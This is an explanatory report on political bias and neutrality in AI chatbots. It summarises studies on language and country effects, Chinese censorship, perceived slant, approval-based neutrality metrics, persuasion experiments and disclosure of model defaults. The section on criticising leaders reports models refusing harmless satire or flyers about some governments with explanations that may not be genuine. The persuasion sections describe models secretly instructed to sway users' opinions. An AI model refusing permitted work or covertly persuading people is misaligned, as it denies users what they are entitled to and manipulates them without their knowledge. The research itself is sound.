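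A model could also reach the middle by agreeing with everything, because some proposals come from the left and others from the right. There are signs that this happened. No model wrote mostly negative texts about any proposal when the prompt was neutral. However, the researchers' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is practically a request for arguments in favour. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) and repealing Sweden's new law on changing legal gender (+0.79), a combination of views that few Swedish voters would hold.

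Grok's results are harder to explain this way. It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92), so its answers were conservative on both proposals even though they pointed in opposite directions. Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It also favoured banning burqas in public much more strongly (+1.36 compared with +0.54). France has had such a ban since 2010, while in Sweden it was still an election issue. American party politics has no close equivalent to this debate, so an American test would probably not have included it.

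### What experts in 15 countries found

Outsiders can also easily misdescribe questions that matter in one country. In Dragomir (2026), *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, local and subject experts wrote short reference texts on 30 topics in 15 countries, such as caste in India and secularism in France. The 2025 versions of eight free chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok) answered in English and in local languages. Other experts then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

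Answers generally sounded neutral, with country averages for neutrality between 3.75 (Argentina and Indonesia) and 4.69 (the United Kingdom). Balance scores were lower in several countries, including Peru (3.38), France and India (both 3.50). An answer can avoid loaded words and still leave out people who are central to the dispute. On West Papua, where many people want independence from Indonesia, chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" without fully reporting the allegations of abuse by security forces. On political extremism in France, several concentrated on the far right and gave less attention to the far left, Islamist networks or state overreach.

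Dragomir suggests that chatbots do better on countries with extensive coverage in English. This would fit the high British scores, but Egypt also did well, and the study didn't measure how much text about each country the models were trained on. The experts had to decide what a balanced answer should contain, and Dragomir accepts that another panel might have scored some topics differently. Grok had the highest overall average, at 4.59, but this was an earlier version than the one in the Swedish study. The tasks were also different, since describing secularism leaves less room for taking sides than writing an opinion piece on deportation.

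### Criticising presidents and kings

A model's default can also change with the country it is writing about, even when the language stays the same. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested this in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Using English prompts, it asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments.

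Five of the ten places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five are Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the comparison is more between restrictive and permissive governments than between Western and non-Western ones. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive group and 14 percent of those about the permissive group.

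Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump all five times but never wrote one against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it said it couldn't produce such a flyer about Xi "or any other political leader". Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the king of Thailand and mentioned the country's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to tell users to support the permissive governments than the restrictive ones, so they didn't simply favor authoritarian rulers. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger. That danger could justify some refusals, since anyone who hands out a flyer at a protest in Bangkok risks prison. It is a weaker reason for refusing to write a limerick, though the models did refuse flyers more often than limericks.

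The study can't identify the cause, and it tested the models through cloud services, not in the apps most people use. It covered only ten places and two kinds of critical text, so it also can't show how models treat governments in general. Whatever the cause, a user can get criticism of some governments more easily than of others, and the model's explanation may not be the real one.

### Official positions as the default in Chinese models

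China's government requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, and to register their services with the regulator before launch. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the authorities can treat discussion of Taiwan's sovereignty as a threat to national security. A question that is open elsewhere therefore has an official answer in China, and a developer takes a legal risk if its model presents both sides.

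In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese models, including Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, and to models from outside China, including GPT-4o and Llama 2. According to the think tank CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the questions and the Western ones 0 to 3 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology doesn't fully explain it.

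In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared how often models refused requests that differed only in the country they concerned. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. General caution about politics would not produce that difference.

The best evidence of which position a model treats as normal is the content of its answers, since refusals show only what it avoids. The US standards agency NIST compared answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, with Communist Party talking points. Its answers matched about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. NIST is part of a government that competes with China over AI, which is a reason to look for other evidence too.

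Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study that trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media, compared nine models current in 2026, using a language model as the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Even its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy", the Communist Party's term for China's political system.

Models from other countries also change with the language. Waight and colleagues report that in blind comparisons, human raters found commercial models' Chinese answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than their English ones 75.3 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Opus were among the models that showed this pattern. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. No Chinese law requires an American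 company to do this. The most likely explanation is the training text, since a government that controls the press also controls much of what people publish in that language. However, the comparison across countries shows only a correlation.

### No single baseline to report

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why one number can't describe a model's neutral baseline. When it wrote in Swedish about Swedish issues, its positions were close to those of Claude, Gemini and Mistral. On China, it was at the far end of the nine models Messing compared. A score from either test would mislead someone using the model for the other subject.

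Averaging the results across languages would hide the differences between them. On immigration, the neutral points in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues are +0.47 for French and −0.45 for English, which average to almost zero. A developer could report that average as a sign of consistency, even though neither French nor English users were getting texts near it.

Amayuelas and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each language and topic, and the same advice would apply to any developer that wants to disclose its defaults. Their design would require 224 numbers per model, and ten neutral passages are too few to measure each one well. The reliability of a single neutral point was 0.40, where 1 would mean that repeating the measurement with new prompts gave the same ranking. By the standard formula for longer tests, reaching 0.8 would take about 60 neutral passages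 for each combination of language and topic, or more than 13,000 per model. The results would still depend on which prompts the developer chose, because changing the prompt moved the scores far more than changing the language did.

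## Which answers people on both sides accept as fair

Researchers can also test an assistant's answers by showing them to people who disagree about politics. They then don't have to decide how many words each argument deserves or rely on a language model to rate the tone. But people may like an answer for reasons that have little to do with fairness, so the results depend heavily on what the researchers ask.

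### How much slant readers see

In May 2025 Westwood, Grimmer and Hall published a study of perceived slant, the political direction human readers see in an answer. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics, including birthright citizenship, tariffs and the death penalty. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared anonymous answers in pairs, making 180,126 evaluations. They said whether one answer, both or neither was biased, and in which direction.

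Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in seven. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

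Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives slant scores for two models, where zero means no slant and negative numbers mean a Democratic one. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and readers saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and readers saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21.

The Democrats' ratings are the most informative part of the study. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side, which researchers call the hostile media effect. This effect could explain why Republicans thought the answers leaned left, but it would make Democrats think the answers leaned right.

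When the researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers, particularly Republicans, saw less slant in them. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models. Some of the improvement may be due to tone. Google's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides, but a reader could also mistake a string of hedges for balance, and a rating of perceived slant doesn't distinguish between the two.

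*AI's Political Architecture* describes a second round with models released by late summer 2025. Readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of five major models, and Gemini was the only one without a noticeable left lean. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers rated as unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans prefer neutral answers to ones that echo their views. That may be right, but people may also be less inclined to call an answer slanted if they like it.

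Models were poor at predicting which answers people would find slanted. This is a problem for OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political bias, which rely on models as graders.

### Maximum equal approval

An answer can favour neither side and still be useless. A refusal, for example, may please nobody. Stray and colleagues therefore want approval from both sides to be equal and as high as possible, a rule they call maximum equal approval.

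*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) first proposed the idea as a way to measure neutrality as Wikipedia's policy defines it. Under that policy, the main participants in a dispute should agree that an article presents their views accurately, even if they agree on nothing else. Stray rejected the simpler rule that an assistant should never change anyone's political views, because a model that followed it would have to withhold the facts most likely to change a user's mind.

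Finding the answer takes two steps. The first is to discard every answer that some other answer beats, by pleasing one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers that remain make up the Pareto frontier. Moving from one of them to another always costs one side some approval. The second step is to pick the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

Chosen answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

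Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' average approval scores. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" on a scale from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1). "Agree" counted as 0.75, so a score of 0.68 means the average response was just below "agree", not that 68 percent approved.

The study's averages across all issues show how the rule works:

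| Answer, tested in 2026 | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | No |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | No |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | No |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | Yes |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | Yes |
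| GPT, two-sided | 0.68 | 0.69 | Yes |

The first step eliminates Grok's default, despite its gap of only 0.01, because the two-sided answer scores 0.08 higher with both sides. It also eliminates Gemini's default, because Claude's scores higher with both sides, and Llama's, because GPT's does. GPT's default remains because the only answer that liberals like more is the one written to agree with them, which conservatives like much less. Of the five answers left, the two-sided one has the smallest gap, at 0.01, compared with 0.06 for Claude's default and 0.12 for GPT's, so it is the most neutral of the eight by this definition.

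### What 7,434 Americans approved of

Stray and colleagues applied the rule separately to each of 20 disputed American policies, from abortion to a universal basic income. On each issue, they assigned participants to a side based on their answers to a standard survey question. The 200 prompts, nearly all lightly edited Reddit posts, included neutral questions and angry ones from each side. In one prompt, a user asked whether immigration agents could arrest a Spanish-speaking neighbour who had slammed a door.

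GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each answered every prompt in about 150 words. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side, then condensed both into a two-sided answer that gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended without taking a position. Each side's case came first in half of the two-sided answers. Each of the 7,434 participants rated one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it. The researchers have released the ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

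The two-sided answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and was the best answer on 12. No other type of answer was best on more than three. About 186 people, split between two sides, rated each type of answer on each issue, so chance could have determined which answer was best on some issues where the ratings were close. The averages over all 20 issues are more reliable.

People approved of two-sided answers almost as much as answers that argued for their own side. Answers that argued for their own side got an average approval of about 0.75, and approval of the two-sided answer was less than 10 percent lower on each side. The drop was larger on a few issues, reaching 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. The answers gave both sides equal space on these issues too, so Stray and colleagues attribute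 the drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

On average, participants rated an argument for their own side about as fair as an answer that presented both sides, or slightly fairer, with a difference of at most 2 percent. A developer who asks users whether an answer was fair could therefore get good ratings for telling them what they already believe.

Liberals liked the default answers of four of the five models more than conservatives did. Grok's average gap was small, but its answers leaned in different directions depending on the issue. Liberals liked them more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Most models' default answers were more popular with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Answers to angry prompts got lower approval than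 answers to neutral ones.

The researchers assigned participants to sides issue by issue. Sorting them by party would have put many on the wrong side of a question. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the general left-right divide, and most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others.

Before GPT-5.4 wrote the two-sided answer, the researchers told it what the two sides were and had it write out both cases. An ordinary assistant lacks this advantage and, when it gets an unexpected question, has to work out for itself who disagrees with whom.

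### Two sides or six

Dividing an issue into two sides leaves out people who hold neither position. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a different ideal, Overton pluralism, in which an answer includes the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the ideal into a score:

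Coverage = views the answer represents ÷ all reasonable views on the question

The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on one another's statements. A program then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one view. An answer counted as covering a view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

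One of the 60 questions was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Stray and colleagues used the same question to divide their participants into two sides, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views on it. An answer might represent only two of them, the view that stricter laws would reduce violence (held by about 61 percent) and a mixed position (about 5 percent). Its coverage would be 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it would raise the score to about 0.66.

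The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, had an average coverage of 0.39. Coverage was still only 0.69 when a view counted as covered if any of the models represented it. These scores are low partly because of the threshold for coverage, since people with the same opinion don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

A model can represent more groups' views than its competitors do and still look partisan to readers. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most views on 15 questions that also appeared in an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, where it ranked as the second most slanted model. Across all seven models, those that readers had rated as more neutral tended to cover fewer views on these questions (correlation −0.41), but with so few models this could easily be chance.

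Adding views to an answer cannot lower its coverage, but it may lower approval. Adding a paragraph for the other side to an answer about abortion would presumably improve its coverage, but many conservatives objected to such a paragraph. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually support or consider defensible. If the answer about guns added two positions that nobody holds, its coverage would still be 0.33, but its validity would drop from 1 to 0.5. Both numbers depend on who supplied the list of views.

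The range of views a model covers may also depend on the information it has about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief, which would leave people with less to challenge the opinion they already held.

Surveys like these are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They replaced one model's human ratings at a time with Gemini's predictions and report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the resulting model scores and the human ones. Replacing only one model's ratings at a time helps keep that correlation high. On the political questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest of the eight scores based on Gemini's predictions but the second lowest based on human ratings.

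### Approval without accuracy

Both sides can approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this and tested only questions about values. On a question of fact, an answer that gives each side an equal paragraph might be just as popular and still create false balance.

They expect their rule to favour accuracy even on factual questions. Each side should mark an answer down for misleading arguments for the other side and for weak arguments for its own, so the answer with the best shared score should contain neither. They also suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust. They leave these ideas for future research.

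The participants' comments give some reason for doubt. Among the answers they liked, they praised the evidence in 10 percent of the default answers but only 3 percent of the two-sided ones. The two-sided answers seem to have won approval without offering much evidence. Also, a misleading argument loses approval only if readers notice the problem, and many won't know enough to notice it.

### Who counts as a side

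Some participants rejected the idea that their issue had two legitimate sides. One responded to a two-sided answer with "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Participants raised this objection to only about one in 250 two-sided answers. They strongly disliked 4 percent of those answers, and roughly a tenth of the complaints mentioned false balance. The objection's rarity doesn't settle whether it is right, since a position can be indefensible even if most people are content to see it in an answer.

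Stray replies that the rule treats people, not their ideas, as equals. A faction shut out of public debate may turn against democracy. And once a dangerous idea has enough supporters to cause a real controversy, ignoring it no longer works. Stray and colleagues would still make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence.

One proposal for deciding how many supporters a view needs is to choose the sides from survey data, using a method that guarantees a place to any like-minded group above a certain size. If an answer has room for *k* sides, the group must make up at least 1/*k* of the population. Stray thinks three to five sides may be the practical limit. With five, the guarantee covers only groups of 20 percent or more. The 5 percent with a mixed position on guns would be guaranteed a place only if the answer represented 20 sides.

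Stray and colleagues also address the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves the status quo. They reply that equal approval gives a small group as much influence over the answer as a large one, which often helps people with less power. But a group gets this benefit only if it is large enough to count as a side.

### When one side is more suspicious

The hostile media effect could keep approval low on both sides. Stray suggested in 2025 that even the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win the approval of only 20 percent of each side. The later results are more encouraging, because each of the 20 issues had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. However, all 20 issues concerned domestic policy.

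A harder problem is that if one side distrusts AI more than the other, equal approval rewards that side for being harder to please. Suppose both sides would give a two-sided answer 0.70, but conservatives take 0.10 off every AI answer on principle, so their score is 0.60. A slightly more conservative answer might get 0.64 from both sides, and the rule would select it although nothing was wrong with the first answer.

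There was little sign of this in the PARETO data, where the two-sided answers had an average gap of only 0.01. But the researchers struggled to recruit enough conservatives and raised the pay for them from $2.25 to $3.00. Conservatives who didn't sign up for a study of AI answers may well trust AI less than those who did, and an answer might have to lean further right to satisfy them too.

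## What a slanted default does to users' opinions, and whether warnings help

People can approve of an answer without noticing that it has changed their minds. To measure such changes, researchers compare the opinions of people who have used an assistant with those of people who used a different one or none. In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the model to favour one side. Such deliberate persuasion can change opinions even if the unintended slant of an ordinary default does not. The choice of sources could also sway people, even when the answer doesn't argue for a position.

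### Suggestions that finish the sentence

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments on writing assistants with a built-in slant, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people who saw these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

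In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who saw slanted suggestions from GPT-4 again moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not. Most participants who saw the suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the slant beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. They measured only short-term effects.

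The results fit an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, one of the co-authors. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. One possible explanation is that people adjust their opinions to match what they have just written. If so, the effect may be weaker when someone only reads an assistant's answer about the news.

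### Eight weeks of passing remarks

The longest experiment found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers secretly changed its instructions for some of them. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

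The hidden instruction moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open argument moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction moved opinion by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by 21. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Across all three questions, the hidden instruction's effect was only just statistically significant.

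The researchers' further analyses suggest why the gap was so large:

| Who is counted | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the hidden instruction | 0.034 |
| Those who received its argument at least once | 0.068 |
| Those who received it, among people with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open argument, measured immediately | 0.36 |

The first doubling is explained by how rarely the chatbot raised basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants in the hidden group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. Timing may explain the second doubling, because most people in the hidden group had days or weeks to forget what they had read. This step is less certain, since people who happened to discuss the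 economy just before the survey may differ from the rest. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to the hidden version's weaker argument, which typically contained 54 words on basic income in the middle of a conversation about something else, while the open version was 212 words entirely about basic income.

Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for arguments received more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of the effect building up. Persuasion was probably easier on this topic because few Americans have firm views on basic income. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues.

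A side experiment on the same platform is closer to what happens when someone asks about a news topic such as the border, because the slanted text was the answer to the user's question. The researchers paid 2,922 participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to be positive about it or to give a balanced account. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The 1-point result shows how little a company could achieve by slipping a subject into other conversations, but it may understate the effect of a slanted answer on people who raise the subject themselves.

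Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that only about 5.75 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent on elections or voting.

### Slanted advice on a city budget

Asking for advice on a decision may leave people more open to influence. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, played the mayor of a city. They divided leftover funds between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, discussed their plan with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then revised it. The researchers had instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neither, without telling participants.

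Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All three versions used similar persuasive techniques but framed the budget differently. For example, the conservative version put more emphasis on security, and the liberal version put more on fairness.

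In a second task, participants asked the model about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. Their opinions usually moved towards the model's side, though not in every combination of party and topic. The researchers measured the effects immediately after both tasks, and nearly half of the participants asked the model what it thought of the budget. Those conditions favour a large effect, so the results don't conflict with the small effect found over eight weeks.

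Knowing about AI seemed to help a little. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their opinions less on topics that conservatives tend to support, but the other comparisons showed a weaker link or none. This is a correlation, based on people's own estimates of their knowledge. About 54 percent of those who used a slanted model recognised its bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

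### When nobody told the model to persuade

The updated version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment comparing deliberate persuasion with a model's ordinary lean. The researchers identified the models that gave the most liberal and the most conservative answers to survey questions about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans considered a proposal on each topic, usually after a three-minute conversation with one of these models. The researchers instructed some models to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

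The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect on which side people took (−0.2 percentage points). Instructing a model to argue for a side added 10.6 points. The researchers measured opinions only once, right after each conversation. The experiment was large enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, but a shift of roughly one point would still fit the data.

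This is good evidence that findings about deliberate persuasion don't carry over to defaults. It is weaker evidence that a slanted default is harmless, because the conversations may not have been very slanted. A model that picks the liberal option in a survey may still discuss the subject evenly. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked five models real users' political questions, a panel of judge models rated between 64 and 80 percent of each model's answers as neutral.

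Matthew Shu and colleagues had 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either in Wikipedia's words or in a GPT-4o summary. The default summaries were factually accurate but led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's text did. In the press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the researchers call the effects modest but suggest they could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts.

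The two studies can both be right, because most Americans already have an opinion on gun control but few have one on a strike in 1919. The history study also compared two texts, so it can't show which was closer to neutral. Velez and colleagues found no compounding over eight weeks, but they tested passing remarks about one policy, not a series of slanted summaries. A default with a slight slant on many unfamiliar subjects could still have an effect that neither experiment would detect.

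### Whether a warning helps

Warnings failed with the writing assistants, but they have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 tried to change participants' opinions on a political question. Some participants first read a short notice that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 percent. Also telling people which side the model would take made no clear further difference. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

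A warning can also make a sound argument less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans, each of whom held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among participants who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. The share who completely abandoned the belief was 34.4 percent without the warning and 22.1 percent with it. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's notice, this warning also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots generally.

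The wording of a warning may matter. In 2024 David Rand told Nieman Lab that a chatbot built to debunk conspiracy theories worked just as well when people knew it wasn't neutral. Telling people that a chatbot isn't neutral is milder than telling them it is against their party. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more.

That could also explain why warnings didn't help users of the writing assistants. A suspicious user can challenge the model in a conversation, but someone writing an essay with autocomplete has no opponent to answer and is busy making the case in their own name. This is a guess, since no experiment here gave the same warning in both settings. Researchers had also slanted the model on purpose in all of these tests. A warning about an ordinary default would have less persuasion to prevent, and it might still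 make people doubt correct answers.

### A chatbot with four articles for each side

Dolan (March 2026) reported in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* that conspiracy believers respond well to chatbots offering balanced news. The underlying study, *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* (Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues, 2026), used a simple program that offered eight articles about climate change and showed a summary of each one the user picked. Four articles supported climate action and four opposed it, including two that alleged a secret plot.

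The first experiment compared 84 Americans who believed in many conspiracy theories with 93 who believed in few. The believers trusted the chatbot more, rating it 5.48 out of 7 against the others' 4.39, though the researchers had expected the opposite. They were also keener to use a chatbot again. But the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought humans were warming the planet, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 58 people chosen for their views on climate conspiracies. Again, the believers were more positive.

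Everyone used the same balanced chatbot, so the study can't show that balance earned the trust. Believers might have liked a one-sided chatbot just as much. They were also younger, which could make them keener on chatbots of any kind. They may also have trusted the chatbot without taking in the other side. In the first experiment, believers chose mainstream articles about as often as other participants did, but spent less time on three of the four. On one, they averaged 13 seconds, compared with 30 for other participants.

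Giving each side four articles is false balance on whether humans are warming the planet, though not on what governments should do about it. The results suggest that people who doubt the mainstream account may be quite happy with such a selection, so their trust doesn't show that it is fair. Equal space might even do more harm in a trusted chatbot, since paired quotations in news stories make experts look more divided than they are. Dubey and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use the chatbot, not whether anyone's view of the science changed. A more useful experiment would have the chatbot state the scientific consensus before offering the same articles, and check whether the doubters still trust it.

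### The effect of sources

None of these experiments isolated the effect of the choice of sources. Velez and colleagues say biased sources could have larger effects than their hidden instruction, but they didn't test this. Citation audits have found assistants linking to far more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones, but these experiments don't show how much that changes users' opinions.

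Testing it would take two comparisons. In one, people would read answers of the same length and tone that took their facts from different outlets, which would show whether the selection of facts changes opinions. In the other, only the names of the outlets would change, which would show whether readers respond to the names, as models do.

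## Whether assistants should disclose their defaults

A user who can't see how an assistant chose its sources, positions and wording can't easily take those choices into account, however much or little they change opinions. A developer could disclose them in anything from a long published rulebook to a few lines under each answer.

| What a developer could disclose | What it would show | What the main developers publish |
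|---|---|---|
| Written rules | How the company wants its models to behave | OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution; xAI's rules are mostly in Grok's prompts |
| System prompt | The instructions in force in one product | Anthropic and xAI publish prompts, with gaps; OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes |
| Test results | How models score on the company's own idea of balance | OpenAI and Anthropic published tests in late 2025 |
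| Source lists and licensing deals | Which outlets the search step can use or prefers | OpenAI names many partners, but none of the three publishes a ranking of outlets |
| Labels on cited outlets | Somebody's rating of each outlet | None of their own; an outside company sells them |
| A note in the answer | The sources, positions and terms behind that answer | Links to sources, but no standard note on positions or wording |

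Most of this material describes how a company wants its models to behave or how they did in a test, and little of it describes a particular answer. OpenAI still gives a good reason to publish rules, which is that they let people tell whether a behavior is intended or a bug. But OpenAI also says that its Model Spec omits some internal policy distinctions and covers only the model, not other parts of the product such as memory and custom instructions.

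Anthropic's constitution has similar gaps. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credit the company with publishing even awkward details, such as that it generally puts its own interests above those of users. But Anthropic explains little about how it uses the document in training and gives only a few broad examples of its more specific guidelines. They also ask how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic affects what it tells someone who is comparing it with a competitor, and the constitution doesn't answer this. At 84 pages, the document is also of little use as a notice to the public. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility, while OpenAI wrote its Spec mainly for people.

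### Defaults that a business can replace unseen

In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI let businesses that build on its models replace the default of answering objectively with a viewpoint of their own, and accepted that the businesses' users might not know. It also treated system messages, which contain the businesses' instructions, as confidential. If the owner of a homework app instructed the model to argue against carbon taxes, a student who asked whether such taxes work would get a one-sided answer that looked neutral, and the model could withhold the instruction without breaking the rules.

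By October 2025, OpenAI had committed to explaining the important rules behind its models' behavior in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, mainly through its Model Spec. It also promised further transparency when system messages or local laws significantly change that behavior. It only encouraged businesses to follow the same principles, so a student using another company's homework app still had no guarantee of disclosure.

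OpenAI says that requiring an explicit instruction to change the objectivity default keeps the change "transparent and legible". This is true when the user gives the instruction, but when a business gives it in a hidden message, the user can't see the change.

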